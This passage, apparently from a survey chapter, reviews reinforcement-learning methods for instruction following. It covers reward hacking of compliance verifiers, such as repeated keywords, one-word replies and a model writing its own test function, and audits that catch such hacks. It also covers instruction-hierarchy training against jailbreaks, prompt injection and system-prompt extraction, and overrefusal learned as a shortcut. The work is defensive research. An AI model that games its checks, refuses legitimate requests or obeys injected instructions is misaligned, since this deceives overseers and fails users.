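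Some hacks are long. Pyatkin and colleagues show an example in which the prompt posed a pricing problem and required the response to contain certain keywords and at least 972 words. The model repeated the keywords over and over and never attempted the problem.

### What the reward leaves out

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to identify what is missing. Let $x$ be the request, $c$ the added instructions and $y$ a response. The goal is a response that is probable given both. The rule makes that probability proportional to a product of two others:

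$$p(y\mid x,c)\;\propto\;p(c\mid x,y)\;p(y\mid x)$$

The omitted factor, $1/p(c\mid x)$, is the same for every response, so it has no effect on which one is best. Taking logarithms gives the quantity to maximise:

$$\log p(c\mid x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)$$

The first term measures whether the response obeys the instructions, and the verifier approximates it. The second measures how likely the response would be if the user had made only the request. IF-RLVR's reward omits this second term. The response "config" scores perfectly on the first term but very low on the second, because it is a very unlikely reply to someone who asks what a function does.

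The derivation assumes that likely responses are good, which is only roughly true. The measurements still fit the derivation. During IF-RLVR, the average per-token log-likelihood of Qwen3-1.7B's responses, given the request alone, fell from −1.50 to −5.91.

A KL penalty should limit such drift, but the coefficient of 0.001 that Yoon and colleagues used was too small to prevent it. Raising the coefficient to 0.05 kept Qwen3-1.7B's quality at its original 3.98, but constraint satisfaction then rose only from 22.22 to 23.00, because the penalty restrains every change, including those needed to follow the constraints.

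### Why a plain likelihood bonus fails

Yoon and colleagues tried adding the missing term to the reward as a bonus of $0.1\,e^{\ell}$ for responses that followed at least one instruction. Here $\ell$ is the response's average log-likelihood per token under the reference model, given only the request. Quality fell to 1.91, lower than without the bonus.

The model had learned to repeat itself. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the next repetition is almost certain, so each repetition raises the average likelihood. Responses grew from 485 tokens to 1,677, and the share of distinct two-token sequences fell from 0.713 to 0.177. The bonus was at most 0.1, but it probably had this much influence because GRPO's normalisation enlarges it in groups where nothing else in the reward varies, as it does with a small format reward.

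### CALIF's three regions

CALIF, short for Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following, rewards likelihood only within a range. Before training, the reference model writes two responses to each prompt, one with the instructions and one without. The trainer then computes the average log-likelihood of each, given the request alone. The first value, $\ell_0$, is the lower bound, and the second, $\ell_1$, is the upper bound. If $v$ is the fraction of instructions obeyed and $\ell$ is the rollout's own average log-likelihood, the reward is

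$$R=\begin{cases}v & \ell<\ell_0\\ v+\alpha & \ell_0\le\ell\le\ell_1 \text{ and } v>0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

with $\alpha=0.1$.

A response below the lower bound fits the request less well than what the model wrote before training, so it gets credit for compliance but no bonus. A response between the bounds gets both. A response above the upper bound is more predictable than the model's natural answer to the request, which suggests repetition, so it gets neither.

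Suppose the bounds are −1.5 and −0.6 and three responses obey every instruction. A one-word reply at −5 gets a reward of 1, a full answer at −1 gets 1.1, and a repetitive one at −0.3 gets 0. If the reference response with instructions is the more likely of the two, the range is empty and CALIF gives no bonus, but responses above $\ell_1$ still get zero.

Across the five models, CALIF raised average constraint satisfaction from 26.98 to 34.64, and quality rose slightly to 4.59. On prompts that the models failed before training and passed afterward, quality fell by only 0.28 points. The ablations on Qwen3-1.7B show the effect of each bound.

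| Training of Qwen3-1.7B | Constraint satisfaction | Quality | Log-likelihood | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.22 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| IF-RLVR | 41.44 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Plain likelihood bonus | 36.78 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.78 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
| CALIF without lower bound | 43.00 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.67 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

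CALIF improved compliance much less than IF-RLVR did, by 7.66 points on average against 17.95. Most of this gap in the table comes from the lower bound, since removing it brought back IF-RLVR's high constraint satisfaction along with its low quality. Some of IF-RLVR's extra points are no loss because they came from responses such as "config", but it is unknown how many.

The size of the bonus, $\alpha$, hardly matters. Yoon and colleagues varied it from 0.001 to 1, and CALIF improved compliance without lowering quality at every value. This is probably because GRPO cancels the size of the gap between rewards when a group has only two reward values. If every rollout in a group obeys every instruction and none exceeds the upper bound, the only possible rewards are 1 and $1+\alpha$.

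CALIF also adds little overhead to training with a KL penalty, which already keeps the reference model in memory. It needs at most one extra pass of that model over each rollout. However, it relies on the reference model answering requests reasonably well, because that model's own responses set both bounds.

### How far to trust the ratings

All the quality scores come from language models, and Yoon and colleagues report no human ratings. The judges' prompt includes depth and creativity, which favours longer answers, and CALIF's responses are more than three times as long as IF-RLVR's in the table. Length can't fully explain the scores, because the plain likelihood bonus produced the longest responses and got the lowest score. In 1,500 direct comparisons judged by GPT-5.6 Sol, CALIF's response beat IF-RLVR's 1,065 times and lost 222 times.

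Three other benchmarks score responses against written criteria that cover content as well as form. On these, CALIF improved on the untrained models in 40 of 45 comparisons, and IF-RLVR in 14. IF-RLVR beat CALIF in four, all on the measure of output format, which is closest to what IF-RLVR's verifiers check. These results are better evidence than the overall ratings, because specific criteria give a judge less room to favour longer responses.

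### Adding a second model's opinion

Earlier remedies ask another model whether the response is any good. Pyatkin and colleagues used a reward model trained on human preferences. If $V$ is the verifier's reward and $S$ the reward model's score, the final reward is

$$F=\begin{cases}V+1 & V>0 \text{ and } S>7\\ V-0.5 & V>0 \text{ and } S\le 7\\ V & V\le 0\end{cases}$$

They chose 7 because it was close to the reward model's average score. The third benchmark in the table, AlpacaEval 2, uses a language model to compare ordinary chat responses.

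| Training of Tülu 3 8B DPO | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and reward model | 86.1 | 30.0 | 31.6 |

The reward model prevented most of the loss in chat quality but also most of the gain on IFBench. The comparison isn't exact, because the combined run lasted 1,100 steps and the team's runs typically lasted about 2,000.

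*IFDECORATOR* (Guo, Liang and colleagues, 2025) adds IntentCheck, which uses a language model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, to judge whether the response fulfils the purpose of the instruction. The reward is 1 only if the response passes this check and every other one. IntentCheck resembles the correctness proxy in PARIF but allows no partial credit.

Thin but compliant answers score very differently under these rewards. The table shows the GRPO advantages for a group of four rollouts with a single instruction, assuming that the second model recognises thin answers and that, under CALIF, full answers fall between the bounds and thin ones fall below the lower bound.

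| Response | Verifier only | CALIF | Reward model | Intent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer, obeys | +1.00 | +1.09 | +1.68 | +1.73 |
| Thin answer, obeys | +1.00 | +0.90 | −0.15 | −0.58 |
| Full answer, disobeys | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.76 | −0.58 |
| Thin answer, disobeys | −1.00 | −1.00 | −0.76 | −0.58 |

CALIF still reinforces the thin answer in this group, but less than the full one. But if all four rollouts obey and only one is a full answer, CALIF gives the full answer +1.73 and each thin answer −0.58. The intent check discourages the thin answer in both groups, but an answer that the judge wrongly rejects loses its whole reward.

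Guo and colleagues built "trip wires" to measure hacking separately from the reward. Each is a test prompt that invites a known shortcut, paired with code that detects it. In one, the model must write a title in double angle brackets, such as <<title>>, and the code checks whether the response copies the placeholder. The model never trains on these prompts, so training doesn't reward it for evading them.

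The intent check reduced shortcuts from 14.53% of prompts to 7.60%. When scripts were the only verifiers, shortcuts peaked at 65.74% of prompts, and a KL penalty did not keep the share low. The version without the intent check scored higher on IFEval, at 90.0%, which illustrates how poorly that score measures hacking. Trip wires catch only the shortcuts that someone has thought of. For example, "config" matches none of the four patterns that Guo and colleagues list.

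A smaller judge prevented shortcuts nearly as well but was worse for the model's general performance. The 7-billion-parameter model's average on 12 general benchmarks fell by 2.25 points when it was its own judge, compared with a rise of 0.23 points with the 32-billion-parameter judge.

Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with judges by giving the same bonus of 0.1 when a judge's score was above average. On both models they tested, a 30-billion-parameter judge gave higher quality than CALIF but lower constraint satisfaction. The quality comparison favours the judge because it scored responses with the same prompt as the final evaluation.

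### Writing the content into the instructions

Goldstein and colleagues changed the task instead. Each prompt in their training set, LIFT-Train, asks for a document with a given outline and attaches instructions to individual sections. Some are ordinary compliance instructions, such as writing a section in German. Others state what the section must discuss, and a language model judges whether it does. As a result, a document that follows the formatting rules but has no real content receives almost no reward.

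Qwen2.5-7B did not collapse under this reward. Its median response stayed between 389 and 533.5 words, and no high-scoring response had fewer than 30 words. But it got little better at following the instructions in other benchmarks. Its IFBench score rose from 27.0 to 27.8, while training on IFTrain raised it to 43.0. On two benchmarks that neither training set resembles, LIFT-Train raised scores by less than a point and IFTrain lowered them by one or two points.

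The judge is the weak part of this design. In 305 human-labeled cases, it accepted 45 of the 78 bad responses and rejected 6 of the 227 good ones, so a good response's expected reward is only about 0.40 higher than a bad one's. When the judge was given the whole document instead of the relevant section, it accepted 68 of the 78 bad responses. Such judges seem to work best on narrow questions about short passages.

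### Auditing some of the passes

A more reliable judge usually costs more, so trainers may want to run it on only some rollouts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, give a theoretical reason to run such audits. They show that what a trainer observes during ordinary RLVR is in general not enough to detect wrongly accepted responses, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct ones. In their experiments, partial audits reduced accepted errors and raised correctness.

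In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied which rollouts to audit and what to do with hacks, which are responses that pass the quick check but fail the thorough one. They used programming and arithmetic tasks, where hacks are easy to confirm. In the programming task, a model could pass by defining its own test function, which the grader then ran.

Their rule is to audit whole groups, starting with those with the fewest passes, until a set fraction of all passes has been checked. GRPO gives a rare success a large advantage, so a hack gains most when few other responses in its group pass. With the sample standard deviation, a hack in a group of 16 gets an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass, 1.68 if it is one of four and 0.56 if it is one of twelve. Auditing groups with few passes therefore corrects the most per response checked.

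The natural penalty for a caught hack is to give it the same reward as an ordinary failure. Suppose a pass earns $a$ and a failure earns $b$, and the only pass in a group is a hack. Lowering its reward to $b$ makes all the rewards equal, so the model learns nothing from the group. The audit keeps training from reinforcing that hack but doesn't discourage it, and hacks in unaudited groups are still reinforced.

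Li and colleagues instead give a caught hack a reward of $2b-a$, which is as far below the reward for failure as the reward for a pass is above it. In the programming task, a pass got $a = 3.5$ and a failure got $b = 0.5$, so a caught hack got −2.5. In a group whose only passes are hacks, this reverses the sign of every advantage and leaves its size unchanged.

Qwen3-4B started training at a point where 24.2% of its rollouts were hacks. The table gives the share of hacks in the last 10 of 40 steps. The audits check a third of all passes in the first three rows that use them, and eight groups per step in the last three.

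| Groups audited | Reward for a caught hack | Hacks at the end |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 53.40% |
| Fewest passes first | −2.5 | near 0 |
| Random groups | −2.5 | 36.33–51.68% |
| Random single passes | −2.5 | 45.62–55.78% |
| Eight with fewest passes | −2.5 | 0.04% |
| Eight with fewest passes | 0.5 | 46.37% |
| Eight random groups | 0.5 | 42.46% |

The extra penalty failed with random audits, and careful selection failed when a caught hack counted as an ordinary failure. Even auditing every pass did not reliably remove hacking when caught hacks counted as ordinary failures, and 21.09%, 1.37% and 8.36% of rollouts were still hacks in three runs. The exact size of the penalty mattered less, and −0.25 also worked in the one run that used it. Auditing a fifth of the passes was enough, but a tenth was too few.

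Nobody has yet shown that these audits work for instruction following. Yoon and colleagues' results are somewhat encouraging, because quality fell most on the instructions that models initially found hardest, and groups for those prompts have few passes. But the audits would have to start early, because few such groups remain once nearly every rollout passes, as in Goldstein and colleagues' run. The audit study also assumes that the thorough check is reliable. A full set of unit tests nearly is, but for an open-ended request the thorough check would be a person or a strong language model, and training would push the model towards whatever that judge overlooks.

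## Training on instructions that conflict

The compliance rewards described so far assume that one response can satisfy every instruction in the prompt. But deployed models often receive conflicting instructions from different sources. The company behind an application writes a system prompt, which the model reads before the conversation starts. The user then adds requests, and the model may also read web pages or tool results that contain instructions.

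OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024) argued that models are open to attack partly because they often give a developer's text the same priority as text from users and third parties. It proposed an instruction hierarchy, in which instructions from a more trusted source override conflicting ones from a less trusted source. OpenAI now uses four levels, in descending order: system messages from the model provider, developer messages from whoever builds the application, user messages, and tool output. Most of the research below uses only a system prompt and a user prompt.

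### Which instructions survive a conflict

Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, define the hierarchy as a shrinking set of acceptable responses. Let $B_0$ be all possible responses and $C_i$ the responses that satisfy the source at level $i$, counting down from the most trusted. Then

$$B_i=\begin{cases}B_{i-1}\cap C_i & \text{if some response is in both}\\ B_{i-1} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

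Suppose the system prompt requires lowercase, but the user asks how many jars the shop has and wants the answer to begin with a capital letter. No response satisfies both sources, so the formula, read literally, drops the user's whole message, including the question. Guo and colleagues' explanation, that the model ignores only the conflicting instruction, is more sensible. To match it, the formula needs a separate set for each instruction. It would then drop only the capital-letter requirement and keep the question, so the right response would be "the shop has 107 jars".

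The designer also needs a test for whether two instructions conflict. *SEIF* (2026), which presents a reinforcement learning method for instruction following, treats instructions as conflicting only if they are logically incompatible, not if they are merely hard to follow. An example is requiring all-lowercase text that includes an uppercase word. By this standard, even "use only lowercase" and "use only capitals" may not conflict on the jar question, because the response "107" has no letters and breaks neither rule.

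### A verifier that tests only the system prompt

When instructions conflict, a fixed hierarchy determines in advance which one takes priority, so no judge has to decide. A program only has to test whether the response follows the higher-priority instruction.

In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models*, Zheng, Balachandran and colleagues (2025) built a training set called VerIH. They took 7,192 prompts from the instruction-following data that Lambert and colleagues made for Tülu 3, and put each prompt's checkable constraint in the system prompt and its task in the user prompt. Claude Sonnet 4 then rewrote half of the user prompts to contradict the constraint while keeping the original task.

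In one example, the system prompt requires the model to highlight at least eight sections of its answer with asterisks, and the user wants a five-step plan for a cheap, healthy meal. The rewritten request adds that the answer should be concise and avoid special formatting or emphasis. The best response is a short plan with eight highlights, since brevity doesn't conflict with the system prompt. The verifier counts highlighted sections the same way as before the rewrite, because the user can't override that rule. *Beyond Oracle* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) also attaches programmatic checkers to synthetic hierarchy data, instead of the model answers that earlier methods relied on.

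Like other compliance checks, this one doesn't test whether the response does the task, so a refusal with eight highlighted words would pass. Rules that forbid something are even easier to satisfy. If the system prompt forbids capital letters, "sorry, i can't help with that" passes whether or not the user's request conflicts with that rule.

Zheng and colleagues trained with GRPO in groups of four for 600 steps. They describe the reward as a function of the final answer alone, with no separate format term, and give no numerical values. If the reward takes only two values, the exact values wouldn't matter under GRPO. The description also leaves open whether a response that meets one of two constraints gets partial credit, and that would matter.

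### What VerIH training improved

The main test was IHEval, a benchmark with conflicting and non-conflicting versions of its tasks. The "before" columns give the untrained models' scores when they were allowed to reason and had the same hint as the trained models. The hint was an instruction to think about how the two prompts relate and to give the system prompt priority. All figures are percentages.

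| Model | Conflict: before | After | No conflict: before | After | IFBench: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 34.34 | 57.21 | 83.62 | 87.04 | 29.25 | 45.97 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.48 | 63.48 | 88.96 | 89.89 | 31.04 | 38.21 |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 19.98 | 38.28 | 47.19 | 69.84 | 19.10 | 33.13 |

Scores on general knowledge and mathematics stayed level or rose. The hint explains part of the final scores, since it had already raised the untrained Qwen3-8B's score on conflicts from 34.81% to 46.48%.

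Part of the gain comes from ordinary practice at following instructions. When Zheng and colleagues left out the conflicting prompts, Qwen3-8B still reached 54.03% on conflicts, a gain of 7.6 points compared with 17 under full training. Phi gained only 2.2 points without the conflicting prompts, compared with 18.3 under full training. These runs may also have used less data, since they omitted half of the training set.

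Even after training, Qwen3-8B failed more than a third of the conflict tests, and some failures had little to do with deciding which instruction took priority. In one test, the system prompt asked for at least ten sentences and fewer than four words in capitals, while the user asked for at most five sentences and at least five words in capitals. The model correctly reasoned that the system prompt took precedence, but then wrote ten sentences that each began with a word in capitals. A reward of zero for that response penalises the correct decision about priority as well as the failure to limit capitals.

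### From formatting rules to safety rules

VerIH contains no safety examples, but a harmful request can conflict with a safety policy in the system prompt just as other user instructions can conflict with a formatting rule there. Zheng and colleagues therefore gave their models a system prompt with safety rules and tested them on two benchmarks. WildJailbreak contains disguised harmful requests paired with harmless ones. TensorTrust contains attempts to override or extract the system prompt, along with ordinary requests. The table gives percentages for Qwen3-8B.

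| Training | WildJailbreak attacks that succeed | Harmless requests handled correctly | TensorTrust attacks that succeed | Ordinary requests handled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 64.05 | 99.20 | 49.13 | 86.79 |
| VerIH | 41.25 | 97.60 | 32.58 | 86.79 |
| VerIH with random rewards | 73.75 | 100.00 | 61.21 | 83.21 |
| VerIH without conflicts | 57.95 | 99.60 | – | – |
| Supervised, filtered examples | 46.15 | 96.80 | 51.09 | 82.64 |
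| Supervised, unfiltered | 35.80 | 94.00 | 42.47 | 79.81 |
| Supervised, unfiltered, LoRA | 19.60 | 96.00 | 31.24 | 80.94 |

The random-reward run is an important control because random rewards have improved Qwen models' mathematics scores. Here they made the model easier to attack, so the gain in resistance to attacks depends on what the verifier checks. It also depends on conflicting prompts, since training without them reduced the number of successful WildJailbreak attacks by only about a quarter as much as training with them.

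The supervised baselines learned from example responses instead of rewards. LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the rest of the model unchanged, blocked more attacks on both benchmarks than reinforcement learning did. But reinforcement learning did not make the model worse at ordinary TensorTrust requests, while all three supervised models handled fewer of them correctly.

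Transfer was more mixed for Phi. Successful TensorTrust attacks rose from 39.50% to 57.93%, while correct handling of ordinary requests rose from 33.30% to 71.70%. Before training, Phi probably resisted some attacks only because it often failed to follow any instructions.

### How refusal becomes a shortcut

Zheng and colleagues also trained models on VerIH with reasoning switched off. Qwen3-8B trained this way handled 77.6% of harmless WildJailbreak requests correctly, compared with 97.6% when trained with reasoning. The figures were 82.0% and 96.0% for Phi, and 92.4% and 98.0% for Qwen3-4B.

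If the models had been tested only on attacks, the damaged ones would have looked better. WildJailbreak attacks succeeded 27.6% of the time against Qwen3-8B trained without reasoning, compared with 41.25% against the version that reasoned. But the model trained without reasoning scored 56.95% on IHEval tasks without conflicts, while the untrained model scored 78.81%, also without reasoning. The lack of reasoning alone can't explain that drop, so training must have taught the model to neglect users even when their requests were legitimate.

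Both versions trained on the same prompts, and the verifier tested only the system prompt's constraint. Half of the prompts contained no conflict, but the verifier didn't check the user's task on those either, so they didn't discourage the models from ignoring it. Reasoning seems to have kept the models answering requests, though the reward never required them to.

Training also produced shortcuts other than refusal. Phi's IFBench score rose to 44.48% when it trained without reasoning, compared with 33.13% with reasoning. When a user asked it to shorten a paragraph and include at least five pronouns, it wrote only "She", "Her", "Their", "It" and "Its", each on its own line.

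### Scoring the user's side as well

One remedy is to score the user's request separately. In *HIPO*, Chen, Luo and colleagues (2026) used a language model to grade each response twice from 0 to 1, once for compliance with the system prompt, ignoring the user prompt, and once for usefulness to the user, ignoring the system prompt. Their 1,800 training prompts were split evenly between conflicting and compatible pairs of system and user prompts.

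HIPO maximises usefulness on the condition that average compliance reaches a threshold $\tau$, which they set at 0.7. It normalises the two scores separately within each group, as GDPO does, and adds them with a weight $\lambda$ on compliance:

$$A = A_{\text{user}}+\lambda A_{\text{sys}}, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda-\eta(\bar r_{\text{sys}}-\tau)\big)$$

Here $\bar r_{\text{sys}}$ is the group's average compliance and $\eta$ sets how fast the weight changes. The weight rises when compliance is below 0.7 and falls when it is above. The designer chooses this target level of compliance, and training adjusts the weight to reach it.

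The table shows scores on conflicting prompts, with compliance before the slash and usefulness after it.

| Reward | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0.61 / 0.35 | 0.64 / 0.32 |
| Compliance only | 0.85 / 0.21 | 0.76 / 0.24 |
| Usefulness only | 0.50 / 0.66 | 0.51 / 0.77 |
| HIPO | 0.70 / 0.56 | 0.70 / 0.64 |

Rewarding compliance alone made both models less useful than they were before training. The VerIH runs without reasoning failed in the same direction. HIPO improved both scores, and compliance settled at the threshold, as expected from the rule for $\lambda$.

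However, a threshold on the average is weaker than a hierarchy, in which the system prompt takes priority in every conflict. The method lets strict obedience on one prompt offset a violation on another. The usefulness score also rewards some violations. If the system prompt forbids direct answers and the user demands one, a judge that sees only the user's prompt scores the response that breaks the rule higher.

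### IH-Challenge

OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) lists three problems in using reinforcement learning to train models to follow an instruction hierarchy. First, the instructions may be too complicated for the model to follow, so a failure is weak evidence of how it prioritizes them. Second, judging a conflict can be subjective, and language model judges make mistakes. Third, models learn shortcuts. The classic example is overrefusal, where the model refuses requests it should have answered.

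Guo and colleagues designed IH-Challenge to avoid these problems. Its tasks are easy apart from the conflict. A system message might require valid JSON or the word "kiwi", or forbid the model from revealing a PIN, and is followed by a lower-priority message meant to make the model break the rule. Such simple rules are meant to exclude muddled failures like Qwen3-8B's ten capitalised sentences.

A Python program grades each task. A language model writes the task, the grader, and a few test responses that should pass or fail. The team keeps the task only if the grader sorts those responses correctly, and then reviews it by hand, because a few tests can't prove that a grader is correct. As in VerIH, only the lower-priority message can be adversarial, so the grader stays valid whatever that message contains.

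They give two examples of why they preferred to judge responses with programs rather than a model. In one, the system message required a sentiment label in lowercase, and a lower-priority message contained an instruction to capitalise it. The trained model correctly wrote "positive", but the judge model marked the attack as successful. If that verdict were used as a reward, it would penalise the behaviour that training is supposed to teach.

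VerIH's conflicts are fixed text, while IH-Challenge generates its conflicts during training. A second model, with its safety guardrails removed, writes a lower-priority message, tests it on the current version of the model being trained, and revises it based on the grader's verdict, up to a set number of tries. The attacking model never changes, but its messages get harder as training goes on because it tests them against an improving model. The tasks also have to stay simple under attack, because otherwise the attacker could make the model fail by turning a small counting task into one with thousands of words.

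### Making refusal fail through the choice of prompts

A model that guards a PIN can withstand every attack by refusing every request. IH-Challenge counters this with anti-overrefusal tasks. In one, the system message contains a secret PIN, and the user asks for a dummy four-digit PIN for testing. The attacking model rewords that harmless request until it looks forbidden, and the defending model fails if it refuses. In another, the system message gives a password and says it isn't confidential.

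These tasks change the average reward for refusing without changing the size of any individual reward. Suppose a helpful model keeps the secret in 90% of attacks and answers 80% of harmless requests correctly. If every prompt is an attack, its average reward is 0.90, while a model that always refuses averages 1.00. If a fifth of the prompts are harmless, the helpful model averages 0.88 and the refusing one 0.80. In this example, the helpful model has the higher average once more than about 11% of the prompts are harmless.

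Subtracting points for each refusal would be a cruder solution. It would require a reliable way to recognise refusals, and it would penalise correct ones too. Under GRPO, a larger penalty would not change the advantages in a group with only two reward values, one for answers and one for refusals. (Guo and colleagues say only that they use a policy gradient method.) Adding harmless prompts does change training, because each one adds a group in which refusals get a negative advantage.

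On a real attack, a refusal keeps the secret, so it gets a positive advantage if other responses in its group reveal the secret. The same refusal lowers the reward on the other prompt, so to do well on both, the model has to work out whether the request really conflicts with the system message.

A bare refusal, such as "I can't help with that," also fails on other tasks. In one family, the model must find something in the user's message, such as the last city named, and return it in an exact format. An ablation shows how the families work together. Each score is an average, and higher is better.

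| Task families in training | Resists conflicts | Avoids overrefusal | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.941 | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.773 |
| No anti-overrefusal tasks | 0.957 | 0.831 | 0.974 | 0.613 |
| Only combined rules and exact-format tasks | 0.924 | 0.899 | 0.957 | 0.751 |

Removing the anti-overrefusal tasks raised resistance and safety by less than two points each and lowered helpfulness by 16 points. The model in the last row was also trained without the single-rule tasks, and it refused less than the model in the row above. Many of the single-rule tasks forbid something, such as swearing or revealing a password, so refusing probably earns the most reward on those tasks.

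*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization (2026)* applies the same idea to preference pairs. A language model rewords harmless requests to include suspicious words, as in "Forget about the history and just explain what Python is." The ordinary answer is the preferred response, and an unnecessary refusal is the rejected one. The method normally requires a wider margin between the two responses when the conflict is greater, but it sets the margin to zero for these pairs.

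### Gains and costs of IH-Challenge

Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on IH-Challenge and a few other tasks meant to preserve its general abilities. Its average score for handling conflicting instructions rose from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 benchmarks. Some of these, including TensorTrust, resemble the training tasks, but scores also rose on conversations that only a language model could grade. The score on conflicts between user and developer messages rose from 0.83 to 0.95, while the score on conflicts between system and developer messages stayed at 0.86.

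The safety results are consistent with VerIH's. With a safety policy in the system message, unsafe behaviour fell from 6.6% to 0.7%. On OpenAI's internal test of malicious instructions hidden in tool output, the score rose from 0.44 to 1.00. On CyberSecEval 2, a public benchmark of similar attacks, the score rose only from 0.88 to 0.91, so the internal result probably overstates the general improvement.

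Training had little effect on science and mathematics scores but made the model a less appealing assistant. Its win rate against OpenAI's o1 on typical chat requests fell from 0.71 to 0.66, and a score meant to reflect users' preferences fell from 0.46 to 0.40. OpenAI's summary lists both declines under the heading "No capability regressions". The score for avoiding overrefusal rose from 0.79 to 1.00 on tasks like those in training but barely changed on TensorTrust, from 0.91 to 0.90. The anti-overrefusal tasks therefore seem to have done more to prevent new refusals than to reduce existing ones.

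The strongest test used 127 paid people who could revise their attacks after each attempt. Their attacks succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against GPT-5-Mini and 11.7% against the trained model, even though they made more attempts against the trained model. Adding a monitor that checked each response lowered the trained model's rate to 7.1%. An attacking model trained by reinforcement learning against the finished model had a low success rate at first, but the rate climbed steadily, which shows that the finished model's training had made attacks harder to find but had not removed them.

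Guo and colleagues describe VerIH as harder to follow, less adversarial and more prone to overrefusal. The overrefusal criticism fits VerIH without reasoning much better than VerIH with reasoning. With reasoning, Qwen3-8B lost only 1.6 points on harmless WildJailbreak requests.

### Conflicts between whole tasks

The conflicts in IH-Challenge and in HieraSuite, a training set from NVIDIA, usually concern a rule about the response. *Improving Instruction Hierarchy by Learning from Goal-Goal Conflicts* (Chen, Kariyappa and colleagues, 2026) separates a task's goal, such as summarising a paper, from its constraints, such as using exactly three bullets. The paper reports no conflicts between two goals in either dataset.

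They built 9,544 such conflicts from simple text operations. In one, the system message says to put the user's message inside XML tags, and the user's message says to swap the case of every letter in the system message. Each operation has a Python function, which can produce both the right response and the one that obeys the wrong source. Only one exact text is right, so neither a refusal nor an empty but compliant answer can match it.

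Chen and colleagues trained on these pairs with DPO and measured performance on tasks with conflicting instructions as a percentage of performance on the same tasks without the conflict. Across four benchmarks of more realistic conflicts, this percentage rose by 34.3 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 19.4 for Gemma 4 12B. Training on the pairs plus part of HieraSuite gave results 18.0 and 10.5 points higher, respectively, than training on that part alone, though the combined set was also two and a half times as large. Average scores on tasks without conflicts changed by less than two points in every comparison.

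Some results exceeded 100%, meaning the model did a task better with a conflicting instruction than without one. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign of over-defence and conclude that training also needs examples without conflicts, which their own set of goal conflicts does not include.

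## Rewards and instructions that apply to the reasoning text

A verifier can check only the final answer, or it can also check the text between the think tags, often called the model's chain of thought. Most of the format rewards described earlier depend only on whether the tags are present, but some rewards, such as DeepSeek-R1's safety score, also evaluate the reasoning.

In the jar question, the lowercase rule covers only the answer. Extending it to the reasoning changes which rollouts GRPO favours. In this group, all four rollouts reach 107, and the reward is 1 if the text the rule covers has no capital letters.

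| Reasoning | Answer | Rule covers the answer | Rule covers both |
|---|---|---|---|
| lowercase | lowercase | +1.00 | +1.73 |
| has capitals | lowercase | +1.00 | −0.58 |
| lowercase | has capitals | −1.00 | −0.58 |
| has capitals | has capitals | −1.00 | −0.58 |

When a lowercase rule covers only the answer, rollouts with lowercase reasoning earn no more reward on average than the others. When the rule also covers the reasoning, a rollout with a lowercase answer loses its reward if its reasoning contains capital letters, which the user may never see.

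An answer-only reward does not require any particular reasoning, but it still changes the reasoning, because rewarding a right answer reinforces whatever text came before it. In toy experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalising a property of the output also suppressed that property in the reasoning, even when it was relevant to the task.

### Reasoning under an answer-only reward

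*Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) tests two assumptions that readers usually make about a model's reasoning: that it produced the answer, and that they could check the answer by following it. The models tested were trained with RLVR.

Their first measure, Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR), cuts the reasoning off after each token and makes the model answer at once. Let $p_k$ be the probability of the model's final answer after $k$ tokens of reasoning, and $p_T$ its probability after all $T$ tokens. Then

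$$\text{CIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\text{JS}\big(p_k\,\|\,p_T\big)$$

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions, here treating each probability as a weighted coin. Suppose a model gives 107 a probability of 0.1 throughout the first half of its reasoning and 0.9 from then on. With base-2 logarithms, each cut in the first half contributes 0.53 and each later cut contributes nothing, so CIR is about 0.27. If the model gives 107 a probability of 0.9 from the start, CIR is 0, and the reasoning made no difference.

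For the second measure, Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR), Yu and colleagues delete the answer from the reasoning and have another model, GPT-4o-mini, work it out twice, once with the question and once without. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 otherwise. They call the measure permissive because reasoning can pass with steps missing. Even reasoning that only restated the question could pass, because GPT-4o-mini could then solve the problem itself.

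When Qwen2.5-3B was trained on 40 kinds of puzzle and algorithmic task, CIR fell on 19 of them and SR fell on 17. On 18 tasks CIR ended below 0.1, which means the model's answer was largely fixed before the reasoning began. Both measures rose reliably only on tasks where training raised accuracy by more than 50 points.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model could solve many of these tasks without reasoning, so they also trained it to answer directly. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, direct training gave similar or better accuracy. This makes the result less surprising, since an outcome reward doesn't favour useful reasoning on a task that doesn't need any. It also means the result may not hold for problems that a small model can't solve in one step.

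A small amount of supervised training on good reasoning before RLVR helped. Adding rewards for CIR and SR to the correctness reward also helped, and it matched the accuracy of ordinary RLVR. These added rewards also apply to the reasoning text, but they score how the reasoning relates to the answer, much as PARIF's separate reward does, and not whether it contains particular words.

### Compliance after training to reason

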